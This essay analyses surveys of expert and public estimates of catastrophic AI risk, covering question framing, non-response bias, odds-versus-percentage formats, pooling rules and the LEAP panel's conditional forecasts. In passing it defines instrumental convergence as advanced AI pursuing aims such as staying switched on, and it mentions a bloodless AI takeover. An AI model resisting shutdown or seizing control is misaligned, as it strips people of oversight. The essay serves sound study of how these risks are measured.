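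Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they can also do every job. At any date, the probability that all occupations are automatable must therefore be at least as high as the probability that all tasks are. Yet the researchers' answers put the date when all occupations are automatable about 70 years after the date for all tasks.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the 70-year gap, but they list some differences between the questions. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, which could explain so large a gap only if respondents thought such a disruption quite likely. Some people may have taken "automatable" to mean that employers have actually replaced the workers, although the question told them to think about feasibility. The occupations question also came after questions about truck drivers,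 surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. This order looks like the best explanation, because someone who has just thought of a job that machines will find very hard is likely to be more cautious about all jobs.

Grace and colleagues describe a third approach in the journal version of their paper. They asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they entered it. Extending that rate of progress gives a median of 19 years. Answers from the same profession, collected in a single survey in the same month, therefore support forecasts of 19, 24 and 93 years.

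These gaps suggest that most AI researchers have no settled number and work one out on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. This doesn't mean they are unusually bad at reasoning. There is little reason to expect their estimates for extinction to be more settled, since it is further from their daily work. Only about 10% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

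A researcher who expects high-level machine intelligence in 24 years will see most of the danger within the next 100 years, while one who expects it in 93 years should place about half of the danger, or more, after that. Adding a 100-year deadline to the risk question changed the answers only a little, which fits the earlier date much better. Researchers who had just worked through a list of occupations that are hard to automate might have given lower risks, at least for the next 100 years. Anyone can check this, because the survey assigned its questions at random and the organizers have published the anonymized answers.

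The framing effects can't show whether the risk estimates are too high or too low. Asking about surgeons may make people too cautious about progress, or leaving surgeons out may make them too bold, and there is no outcome yet to check either answer against.

### The 85% who did not reply

About 15,700 of the 18,500 researchers who received the 2023 survey invitation did not respond. A reader commenting on Grace's online summary, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), argued that many AI researchers aren't worried about the technology, and that such people may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently. This problem is called non-response bias, and in principle it could be severe, because groups of researchers differ. In 2016, for example, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates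 in North America expected it in 74.

AI Impacts replies that the topic of risk could hardly have kept people away, because the invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Extinction first comes up on the third page of questions. About 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering any, but 95% of those who answer at least one reach the end. If the subject put many people off, more of them should have quit when they reached it. Some invitees could still have guessed the topic, since the invitation named the organizers and linked to earlier surveys, which had been in the news.

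The organizers also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. Compared with the average invited researcher, people in industry were 61% as likely to reply, women 66%, researchers with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%. These differences don't seem to matter much for the risk figure. Industry and academia had the same median for extinction, 5%. Respondents educated in Asia had a median of 10%, so a survey with more of them would, if anything, have found a higher risk. But public profiles don't show what people think about extinction, and Grace and colleagues conceded in 2017 that they could not rule out bias from characteristics they hadn't measured.

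A more direct test is to set aside everyone with a strong interest in the subject. Among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median for extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. Among those who had thought about them a lot, it was 9%. (A table in the 2023 paper suggests a much wider gap on the five-outcome question: 71% of those who had thought a lot gave the worst outcome more than 10%, against 34% of those who had thought little. Another table in the same paper gives both groups a median of 5% for that outcome, which is impossible if 71% of one group went above 10%.)

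This rules out the idea that worried activists produced the 5% figure. It is a weaker answer to the reader's objection that skeptics didn't take part. A researcher who has barely thought about extinction but will fill in a survey for $50 may differ from a skeptic who recognizes the organizers' names and deletes the email.

How many such skeptics would it take to change the result? In the 2023 round, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%. The median for everyone invited would drop below 5% if fewer than half of them would have said the same. With 15% replying, the break-even share x among those who didn't reply satisfies

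0.15 × 0.578 + 0.85x = 0.5,

so x is about 48.6%, only nine points below the share among respondents. Suppose that non-respondents are just like respondents, apart from a group who stayed away because they think the danger is nonsense and who would all have answered below 5%. That group would have to make up about 16% of non-respondents. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of them declined for reasons connected with their opinions, and considers even this unlikely. On that evidence the 5% median survives, though without much room to spare.

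Even if non-respondents were only half as likely as respondents to give 5% or more, a third of all the researchers invited would still do so. The survey is therefore good evidence against the idea that hardly anybody in the field takes the danger seriously, though it does not reliably show that the profession's median is 5% rather than 2%.

### Surveys that do not ask how likely it is

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking AI researchers for probabilities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they argue that doing so treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides how uncertain they are and how much their views differ. In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and asked, among other things, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% of the answers concerned existential risk.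 The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs.

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for their survey, counting everyone who started it. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%, counting only the 4,260 replies that O'Donovan and colleagues analyzed. O'Donovan and colleagues did not pay respondents, and they accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

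The 3% is a share of people and the 5% is a probability, so the first doesn't refute the second. A researcher who is certain that AI will fill elections with fake videos, and who also sees a 5% chance of extinction, could reasonably name the videos rather than extinction. The 2023 respondents seem to have thought this way. When asked how much concern various AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, more than for any other scenario.

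The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives as much as 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one category, which would be about level with malicious use. Combining the various kinds of bad or careless use in the same way gives nearly 25%. The open question therefore shows that extinction is not at the front of most researchers' minds, which a request for a probability could not show, but it doesn't show how likely they think extinction is.

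In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In the 2023 survey, 35% had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% had said faster. Opinion may well have moved in those three years, but the questions differ, and the respondents may differ too. Support for a slowdown is also a policy preference, which a researcher might hold because of a 30% chance of extinction, a 1% chance, or AI's effect on employment, so P(doom) can't be worked out from the result.

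### Safety researchers and everyone else

Field asked his 111 participants to rate their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5, so his survey didn't ask for probabilities either. Participants also rated how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals. Among all participants, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

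People who knew AI safety concepts tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Professional groups differed more. On the statement that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

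Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the arguments, but his evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and rejecting the statement about overstated risks was 0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The safety researchers' averages on the nine statements are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from the fellowship program in which Field did the study.

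He ran an experiment that could have separated the two explanations. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned short texts: an excerpt on the alignment problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a dramatic scenario of the near future, an older warning about technology in general, or a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Agreement with the statements hardly changed, whichever text people read. If ignorance of the arguments were the main cause of skepticism, a clear statement of them should have changed people's answers at least a little. But only 87 participants got that far, about 22 for each text, and five minutes of reading gives little exposure to the arguments.

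A small survey from 2021 offers the best comparison of how much the probabilities differ between questions. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. Their median estimate was a 20% chance that humanity doing too little technical safety research will make the future drastically worse than it could have been. The median was 30% for the same loss caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

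The question about AI systems' behavior resembles the AI Impacts question on loss of control, to which the median machine-learning researcher answered 10%. Bensinger's question covers more outcomes, because a future can fall far short of its potential without anyone dying or losing power. That would explain some of the threefold gap, and most of the rest is probably due to his choice of respondents. Safety researchers have studied the arguments for longer than almost anyone else, but Narayanan and Kapoor's point about who becomes an expert applies especially to them. A survey taken after they chose the work can't separate what they have learned from what they believed when they started.

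## Percentages or odds: how the answer scale and the pooling rule move the result

The best-known evidence that asking for percentages may push answers up is Karger's favorite result, in which the public's median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. It comes from a survey of 912 college graduates that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament. The graduates were largely from the UK and the US, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute. The survey first asked for percentages, which gave a median of 5% for human extinction from any cause.

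In a follow-up with the same sample, the institute first showed people ten events and their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then answered in a new format, filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median estimate for extinction from any cause was now 1 in 15 million.

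The estimate for AI fell from 2%, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. The estimate for all causes fell by a factor of 750,000. By comparison, the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters differ by a factor of only eight.

The new answers aren't obviously better than the old ones. The public's new figure for the chance of human extinction from all causes was less than a tenth of a commonly quoted estimate for asteroids and comets alone, which is about one in a million per century. The old figure at least turns up repeatedly. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024), in *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, also found a US median of 5% for extinction this century. But the answers may match because people round in the same way.

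The ratio of the median for AI to the median for all causes hardly changed between the two forms. It was 40% in the first and 50% in the second. People may have a fairly steady sense of how dangers compare with each other but almost no sense of how large each danger is.

### Two changes at once

The follow-up differed from the original survey in two ways, and either could have lowered the answers. First, it included a list of rare events, which may have anchored respondents, meaning that the numbers they had just read, such as "1 in 10 million", pulled their own estimates down. Second, it asked for odds instead of percentages. A respondent giving odds of "1 in X" can make a probability a thousand times smaller by adding three zeros to X, but with percentages has to write something like 0.002% instead of 2%.

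The forum writer titotal, who is skeptical of high estimates of extinction risk, expects the switch to odds to have a large effect even with few examples. People hear odds for lotteries and percentages for elections. A chance of 0.1% feels low to them and 1 in 1,000 feels high, although the two are equal. Another reader thought the list of rare events probably had a larger effect. The institute's data can't show which mattered more, because nobody saw only the list or only the odds.

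An experiment with six groups could separate the effect of the answer format from the effect of the examples. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would answer in percentages and half in odds. Within each half, a third would see no examples, a third would see common events such as rolling a five with a die, and a third would see rare ones. The examples would match the group's format, so people answering in percentages would see lightning listed as 0.0003%. Each person would answer only once. The experiment would also show whether the two effects reinforce each other. For instance, rare examples might lower the answers only when the format makes small numbers easy to write.

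This would not be expensive, because 100 people in each group should be enough. If individual answers have a standard deviation of three powers of ten, the difference between the two groups' averages on a logarithmic scale would have a standard error of about 0.4 powers of ten, while the effect to be explained is nearly six powers of ten.

Some of the fall may also come from how much medians can vary between samples. In 2017, Spencer Greenberg ran several surveys about extinction on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. According to *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, two of Greenberg's samples, each with more than 200 people, answered identically worded questions about the next 50 years. The median was 1% in one sample and 0.00001% in the other, a 100,000-fold difference.

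The later survey, from 2018, shows how this can happen. It asked 395 Americans to type in a percentage. For extinction within 50 years, 34% of them typed 0, 19% typed 1, and only 5% gave anything in between. The median was 1%, but it would have been 0% if most of the people who typed 1 had rounded down. When answers cluster on both sides of a wide gap, a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one cluster to the other.

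Asking people how sure they are doesn't reveal whether they chose a small percentage carefully. In the 2018 survey, the median confidence in the 50-year estimate was 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. A reader's suggested explanation is that someone who is certain that extinction is very unlikely types 1% because it feels like the bottom of the scale, and then reports high confidence. That person may never have considered whether 1% is the right number.

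### What an expert may mean by 5%

Titotal makes the same argument about experts. Most percentages in everyday life lie between 1% and 99%, and so do most answers in a typical questionnaire. An AI researcher who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely but not impossible will look for a number that seems extremely low on that scale, and may write 5%. But 1 in 20 would look alarmingly high next to the chance of being struck by lightning, and the same researcher might then write one in a million. Once the researcher has given a percentage, they will find it harder to change because they have a number to defend.

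An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, replying in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. They had thought about framing when they designed the tournament but had not spent much time on this kind. The employee still expected the tournament's participants to be less affected than the public, because most of the experts had already formed views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

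Titotal agreed with that ordering but pointed out that it still allows large changes in the superforecasters' and experts' estimates. Suppose a switch to odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, and both groups were still much steadier than the public, as the employee predicted. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' from 3% to about 1 in 330,000, which would make the experts slightly less worried than the superforecasters.

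The tournament's answers count against the simplest version of titotal's argument. For AI extinction by 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.0001% and the experts' was 0.02%, so both groups were willing to give percentages far below 1%. This is limited reassurance, though, because the public's median for 2030 was also tiny, at 0.001%, and its estimate for 2100 still fell sharply when the answer format changed.

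The employee's defense also applies only to people who spent months on the questions, not to the thousands of researchers who spent about 15 minutes on the AI Impacts survey. Titotal's reading is most plausible for these researchers, though it can't explain all of their answers. Many gave at least 10%, and a researcher who writes 25% presumably doesn't mean "extremely unlikely". Those who wrote 1% or 5% might mean that, and there are enough of them that the median could fall a long way if they answered in odds, even if everyone above 10% kept the same estimate.

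No published study appears to have given AI experts or superforecasters the extinction question in both formats, so the size of the effect on them is a guess. The best guide is research on other professionals.

### How a list of answers steers the reply

Mental health professionals often have to judge whether a patient will become violent. In *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, Slovic and Monahan (1994) gave short descriptions of eight invented patients to 137 forensic clinicians with an average of 12 years in practice. For each patient, the clinicians chose from a list the probability that the patient would harm someone else within three years.

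About half of the clinicians used a list that ran from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. The rest used one with six options at or below 10%, the lowest being "less than 1 chance in 1,000", and a single option for everything above 40%. The mean estimate was 41% on the first list and 19% on the second. (To calculate the second mean, Slovic and Monahan had to assign a value to "greater than 40%", and chose 70%.) A group of mostly university students, who judged 32 descriptions, averaged 44% on the first list and 12% on the second. Professional experience therefore reduced the effect from a factor of 3.7 to 2.2.

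The clinicians' other judgments were much steadier. They called about a third of the patients dangerous whichever list they used, and the patients came out in almost the same order on both lists, with a correlation of 0.99. Slovic and Monahan conclude that people had treated the options as a rating scale, marking how far up it a patient belonged and paying little attention to the printed numbers. The students' answers fit this well, since the typical student started calling patients dangerous at 60% on the first list and at 20% on the second, and both options are about three fifths of the way up.

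Instruction doesn't seem to remove the effect of the answer scale. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, sent summaries of real cases to members of a professional academy for psychiatry and law, and 409 replied. The clinicians again gave lower estimates when the list of answers had more small options, even after instruction in making such judgments, and even when they judged frequencies (how many patients out of a given number) instead of probabilities.

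Estimates were also lower when given as frequencies than as probabilities. Yet for the same likelihood, clinicians considered a patient more dangerous when it was expressed as a frequency, apparently because frequencies bring frightening images to mind. This supports titotal's idea about odds. If "1 in 1,000" feels more threatening than "0.1%", someone who wants to express a mild worry in odds has to give a smaller probability.

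These experiments changed professionals' estimates by a factor of about two, far less than 600,000. But the clinicians were judging fairly common events, and neither list in the 1994 experiment let them answer much below one in a thousand. The experiments show that expertise doesn't make people immune to the effect of the answer scale, but they don't show how far an estimate would fall on a scale with no lower limit.

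Surveys of AI risk have also used lists of probabilities. Rob Bensinger let respondents write any probability in his own survey of people working on long-term AI risk, and he objected to the list in a similar survey. That list offered 33 options, starting at 0.0001%. Fourteen were below 10% and only two were above 90%, which Bensinger thought would make respondents see low answers as normal. The low options also came first, and he had to scroll down three pages on his screen to see 65%, though he doubted that the order mattered much.

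The middle option on such a list is 20%, compared with 50% on a list from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. If people use these lists as Slovic and Monahan's participants used theirs, a respondent who feels "about medium" on AI risk would pick the middle option on either one, and so give a number two and a half times higher on the evenly spaced list.

A reader of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, which reports Bensinger's free-response survey, asked why the survey's figures differed so much from earlier estimates by people at the same organizations. The reader considered different definitions, different deadlines, chance, and an unusually pessimistic set of respondents, and found none of them likely to explain the gap. Differences in format are another possible explanation, but without random assignment nobody can say how much they contributed.

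A list of options can also cut off small answers. In a 2013 survey of the public in four countries, the lowest option for extinction within 100 years was 1%, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", so the median could not have been one in a million. About 24% of respondents chose 50% or more, compared with 13% of the Americans who typed in their own figure in 2018. The two surveys differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to the list.

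As a remedy, Slovic and Monahan suggested placing each case on a scale alongside events whose frequencies people know and agree on, so that the numbers would mean something. The institute's follow-up did roughly that with its list of coins, lightning and presidents. The list can therefore be seen either as an anchor that distorts people's answers or as a scale that makes them meaningful. Karger and Atanasov's tests on events of known frequency could show which it is if they also vary the list, since a scale is of little use if people's answers change whenever its examples do.

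Later work connected with the institute compared two other formats. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues asked 1,147 people recruited online about quantities such as the dollar's exchange rate against the ruble in May 2024. In one format, people assigned probabilities to ranges of values. In the other, they named the values that they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding. The second format was much better at identifying consistently good forecasters. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and last surveys was 0.58, against 0.26 for the first format. But some people mistakenly gave lower values for higher percentages. The study did not test experts or very rare events, and a yes-or-no question about extinction has no range of values to ask for, so the study does little to settle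 the argument over odds.

### Turning many answers into one

Even if everyone reported exactly the probability they believed, someone would still have to choose a pooling rule, the formula that combines many estimates into one. Suppose five people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%.

The median is 5%. The mean is the sum divided by five, 66.1 / 5, or 13.2%. The third common rule is the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root:

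(0.001001 × 0.010101 × 0.052632 × 0.111111 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0358.

Converting the odds back to a probability gives 0.0358 / 1.0358, or about 3.5%. The highest of the three results is nearly four times the lowest, even though all three come from the same answers.

| The five answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 5% | 13.2% | 3.5% |
| The lowest becomes 0.0001% | 5% | 13.2% | 0.9% |
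| The highest becomes 90% | 5% | 21.2% | 5.3% |

Neither change affects the median. It is the safest choice when some respondents may have misread the question or typed nonsense, and using it requires only the assumption that the person in the middle represents the group reasonably well. But it discards whatever the people at the ends know, and it can shift sharply when opinion is split, as Greenberg's surveys showed.

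The mean barely changes when the low answers get even lower. It is exactly right if one of the five people is correct, each is equally likely to be that person, and nobody can tell which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a similar example, in which one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and the listener knows nothing about the subject and has no idea whom to trust. The mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%. If the experts are working from rival theories and only one theory can be true, 5.5% is the probability the listener should give the event.

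The geometric mean of odds treats an extreme estimate as a sign of strong evidence. Suppose two people know little and say 10%, while a third has inside information and says 0.01%. If the third person becomes surer and moves even closer to zero, the mean stays near 7%, but the geometric mean keeps falling. If everyone agrees that some discovery should triple the odds of catastrophe, the geometric mean of the odds triples too, so the group gets the same result whether it pools before or after updating. With the mean, the order changes the result. For the original five answers, updating first and then averaging gives 23.4%, while averaging first gives 31.4%.

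The geometric mean gives too much weight to very small numbers. A single answer of exactly zero makes the pooled estimate zero, whatever the other four people answer, and some participants in the 2022 tournament did answer zero. The geometric mean also magnifies any error caused by the answer scale. If one of the five wrote 0.0001% only because they could see a list of rare events, the pooled estimate falls by three quarters.

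On ordinary questions, the geometric mean has done slightly better than the median or the mean. Across about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its average Brier score was 0.130, against 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean (lower is better). These differences are small, and the forecasters had feedback and practice on such questions, so the results are weak evidence about which rule works best when estimates span several powers of ten and the event has never happened.

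No pooling rule can be right in every case, because the correct answer depends on what the forecasters know. Suppose a dealer gives three players one card each from a jack, a queen and a king, and the king wins. Two players look only at their own cards, and each says the third has a 50% chance of winning. All three pooling rules return 50%. But neither player could have said 50% while holding the king, so the third player must have it, and the true probability is 100%.

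For a decision about a precaution, the mean is often the natural choice, because the expected loss is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss. A precaution that would remove the whole risk and costs 10% of what a catastrophe would destroy is worth buying if the probability is 13.2%, but not if it is 5% or 3.5%. However, the mean is a good choice only if each of the five estimates deserves to be taken seriously. In a large survey, the mean mainly reflects how many people gave big numbers. Greenberg's means stayed between 11% and 18% across all his surveys, while his medians ranged from 0.00001% to 1%. The same could be true of the institute's follow-up with the public. If only one respondent in fifty had answered "1 in 2", the mean would have been at least 1%, not one in 30 million.

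Pooling probability estimates first can mislead when a decision depends on a quantity that isn't proportional to the probability. Suppose one expert puts the chance that an institution will collapse at 10% a year, another puts it at 0.1%, and a donor wants to know how long the institution is likely to last. The first estimate implies an average lifetime of 10 years and the second 1,000 years. If the donor thinks the two experts are equally likely to be right, the expected lifetime is the average, 505 years. Averaging the probabilities first gives 5.05% a year, which implies a lifetime of only about 20 years. The donor does better to work out the consequences of each estimate separately and then combine them, which is possible only if whoever collected the estimates has published all of them.

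## What counts as a catastrophe, by when, and on what course of AI progress

Answer scales and pooling rules can change an estimate even when everyone has the same event in mind. Estimates also differ because the events differ in how many people must die, by what date, and what forecasters must assume about AI in the meantime. These differences are legitimate, since a narrower event should get a lower number, but their size is hard to judge when each study has different forecasters and a different event. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked the same people about several events in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

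### Who is on the panel

LEAP began in June 2025 and surveys its members about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public.

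The organizers wanted experts whom a government might consult, such as highly cited researchers and staff at companies that build leading models. Of the roughly 4,000 such people on their lists, 280 (7%) took part, and most of the other participants seem to have joined on the recommendation of someone already invited. People with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of respondents but only 14% of the people the organizers first targeted, while staff of top AI labs made up 8% of respondents and 18% of those targeted. Weighting the answers to correct for these differences hardly changed the results.

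Experts receive about $167 for each survey and superforecasters about $83. The organizers also award prizes for accuracy and for well-argued reasons. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes on five or six questions, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. The accuracy prizes can do little to improve answers to questions about catastrophe, for the same reasons as in a tournament.

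### From 50 deaths to 800 million

The ninth survey, Wave 9, ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for the experts.

| Event | AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Not specified | – | 62% | – |
| AI catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
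| AI catastrophe | Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Catastrophe on that scale from any cause | Rapid | – | – | 15% |

The figures for harm from AI range from 0.08% to 62%, a factor of almost 800, even though they come from the same panel in the same survey.

Severity has the largest effect on the estimates. Any AI catastrophe would also count as one of the smaller events, so dividing the probability of a catastrophe by 2050 by that of a smaller event gives roughly the chance that a future with a smaller event also contains a catastrophe. That chance is between 2% and 8%, which is high given that the death toll rises from 50 to over 800 million. The same calculation for air crashes or mine collapses would give practically zero.

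The experts may believe that AI disasters, unlike air crashes, have no natural limit on their size. They may also have chosen 1% and 5% because these feel like the bottom of the scale, as the forum writer titotal suspects AI researchers in general do. The median of 0.08% for 2030 counts against that explanation, since many of these experts were willing to give estimates well below 1%.

Which group looks most worried also depends on how severe the event is. Superforecasters put the probability of the smaller event at 70%, experts at 62% and the public at 35%. But in 2022 the public's median estimate for extinction from AI, given as a percentage, was 2%, about five times the superforecasters'. The public therefore can't be described as simply more or less afraid of AI than forecasters are, although the samples differ.

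The smaller event can also qualify without killing anyone if it does enough damage. The median expert expects the cybercrime losses Americans report to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid. A forecaster who counts a long campaign of AI-assisted fraud as one event should therefore give a higher probability than one who thinks of a single accident. The same damage would count as a catastrophe in the MIT Delphi study, which *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports in full.

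A bloodless AI takeover falls outside LEAP's definition and could also fall outside the 2023 adversarial collaboration's definition of existential catastrophe. One forum reader thought the 2023 definition covered only about a quarter of the existential risk they expected from AI, because they saw no reason for the economy to collapse after a typical AI takeover.

Forecasters also disagree about what it means for AI to cause a catastrophe. The institute divided each expert's estimate of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by their estimate for a catastrophe from any cause. The median share was 67% if AI progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate risks. If an engineered plague killed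 a billion people and its makers had used a chatbot, the first group would probably count it as an AI catastrophe and the second might not.

### What the date and the scenario add

Moving the deadline from 2050 to 2100 doubles the estimate in both scenarios. Moving it from 2030 to 2100 multiplies the estimate by 10 if progress is rapid and by 25 if it is slow. In the rapid scenario, the medians imply a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about 0.1% a year after that. In the slow scenario, the yearly risk is about 0.02% until 2030, nearly 0.05% from then until 2050, and 0.02% after that.

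Yearly rates let us compare forecasts with different deadlines. Evan Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" in September 2026 covered the following decade. The panel's rate for rapid progress implies a risk of about 2% over the same decade, and that is for an event less severe than the death of everyone. Hubinger's estimate is therefore at least five times the median expert's, even if both expect AI to advance very quickly.

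The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, whether or not companies have put it to use. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a similar set. In its slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all of the programming jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does years of research in months or days.

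Critics say that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. The institute replies that respondents choose the best match among the three scenarios, so "slow" also covers a future in which AI stops improving. This makes the 2% harder to interpret, because it averages over a world with no further progress and one with useful household robots.

The institute says that faster progress increases the risk roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is 12.5. Neither ratio measures how much a government would reduce the risk by slowing AI down. Progress might be slow because of a technical barrier or because governments had agreed on strict controls, and the controls could reduce the risk in ways that a barrier would not.

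The Forecasting Research Institute used the same design to ask about benefits in its next survey. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects Americans' life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years after rapid progress and 85 after slow progress. The panel therefore associates rapid progress with longer lives as well as with the greater danger reported in Wave 9.

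### A 23% that was not a probability

The institute's summary of Wave 9 gives no median for moderate progress and no overall probability of an AI catastrophe. To work out an overall figure, a reader would need the probability the panel assigns to each scenario. LEAP's first survey seemed to provide those probabilities. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress.

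The experts had answered a different question. The institute asked them what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The question, including descriptions of the scenarios, ran to three and a half pages. Yarrow Bouchard, a forum user, noticed the mismatch, and titotal worked out its consequences.

Titotal distinguished between the probability of rapid progress, the probability that "rapid" would be the panel's most common answer, and the share of the panel that would answer "rapid". The institute had asked for the share, but a footnote described the results as the probability that the panel would choose "rapid", and the main text presented them as the probability of rapid progress.

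These questions have different answers even for someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to recognize it if it happens, and 20% to say "rapid" even if it doesn't. Her expected share is

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%.

The institute scores this question by squared error, so her best answer is 35%. Under absolute error, it would be 20%, the share she considers most likely. Neither number is the 23% she believes. Inferring a forecaster's belief from an answer is just as unreliable. An answer of 50% could come from someone who gives rapid progress an even chance and expects a unanimous panel, or from someone who expects the panel to split evenly whatever happens.

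Many respondents probably didn't notice the difference either. One superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question. The published average therefore probably mixes answers to different questions, and nobody can separate them afterwards.

The institute corrected the wording and now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that the world is closest to the rapid scenario. It defended the question on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the institute will be able to count the panel's votes and reward whoever predicted them. Ezra Karger added that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings. Titotal accepted that this was one question out of 18 but considered it a key one. Titotal suggested asking people directly for their own probability, then adding a second question that the institute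 can score.

Intersubjective scoring involves the same trade-off. The organizers gain something they can check, but they learn less directly what each person believes.

The institute handled a later question about the panel more carefully. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The experts' median was 80%, and their median date for this, assuming it happens, was 2050.

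The text reports both figures correctly, but its heading shortens them to a "median forecast" that AGI will occur by 2050. If AGI has an 80% chance of ever occurring, and a 50% chance of occurring by 2050 if it ever does, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50% around 2057.

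### Putting the scenarios back together

The multiplication for AGI is a simple case of the law of total probability. If exactly one of three scenarios must occur, the probability of a catastrophe C is

P(C) = P(slow) × P(C if slow) + P(moderate) × P(C if moderate) + P(rapid) × P(C if rapid).

The result is a weighted average of the three conditional forecasts, with the probabilities of the scenarios as the weights.

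LEAP's 23% and 28% can't serve as weights, so the following example borrows them from a different group. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave slow progress an average of 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. That survey also asked what a panel of experts would judge, but it did ask for probabilities. For catastrophe by 2100, take the LEAP experts' 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, and assume 5% for moderate progress. Then

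P(C) = 0.386 × 2% + 0.474 × 5% + 0.140 × 10% ≈ 4.5%.

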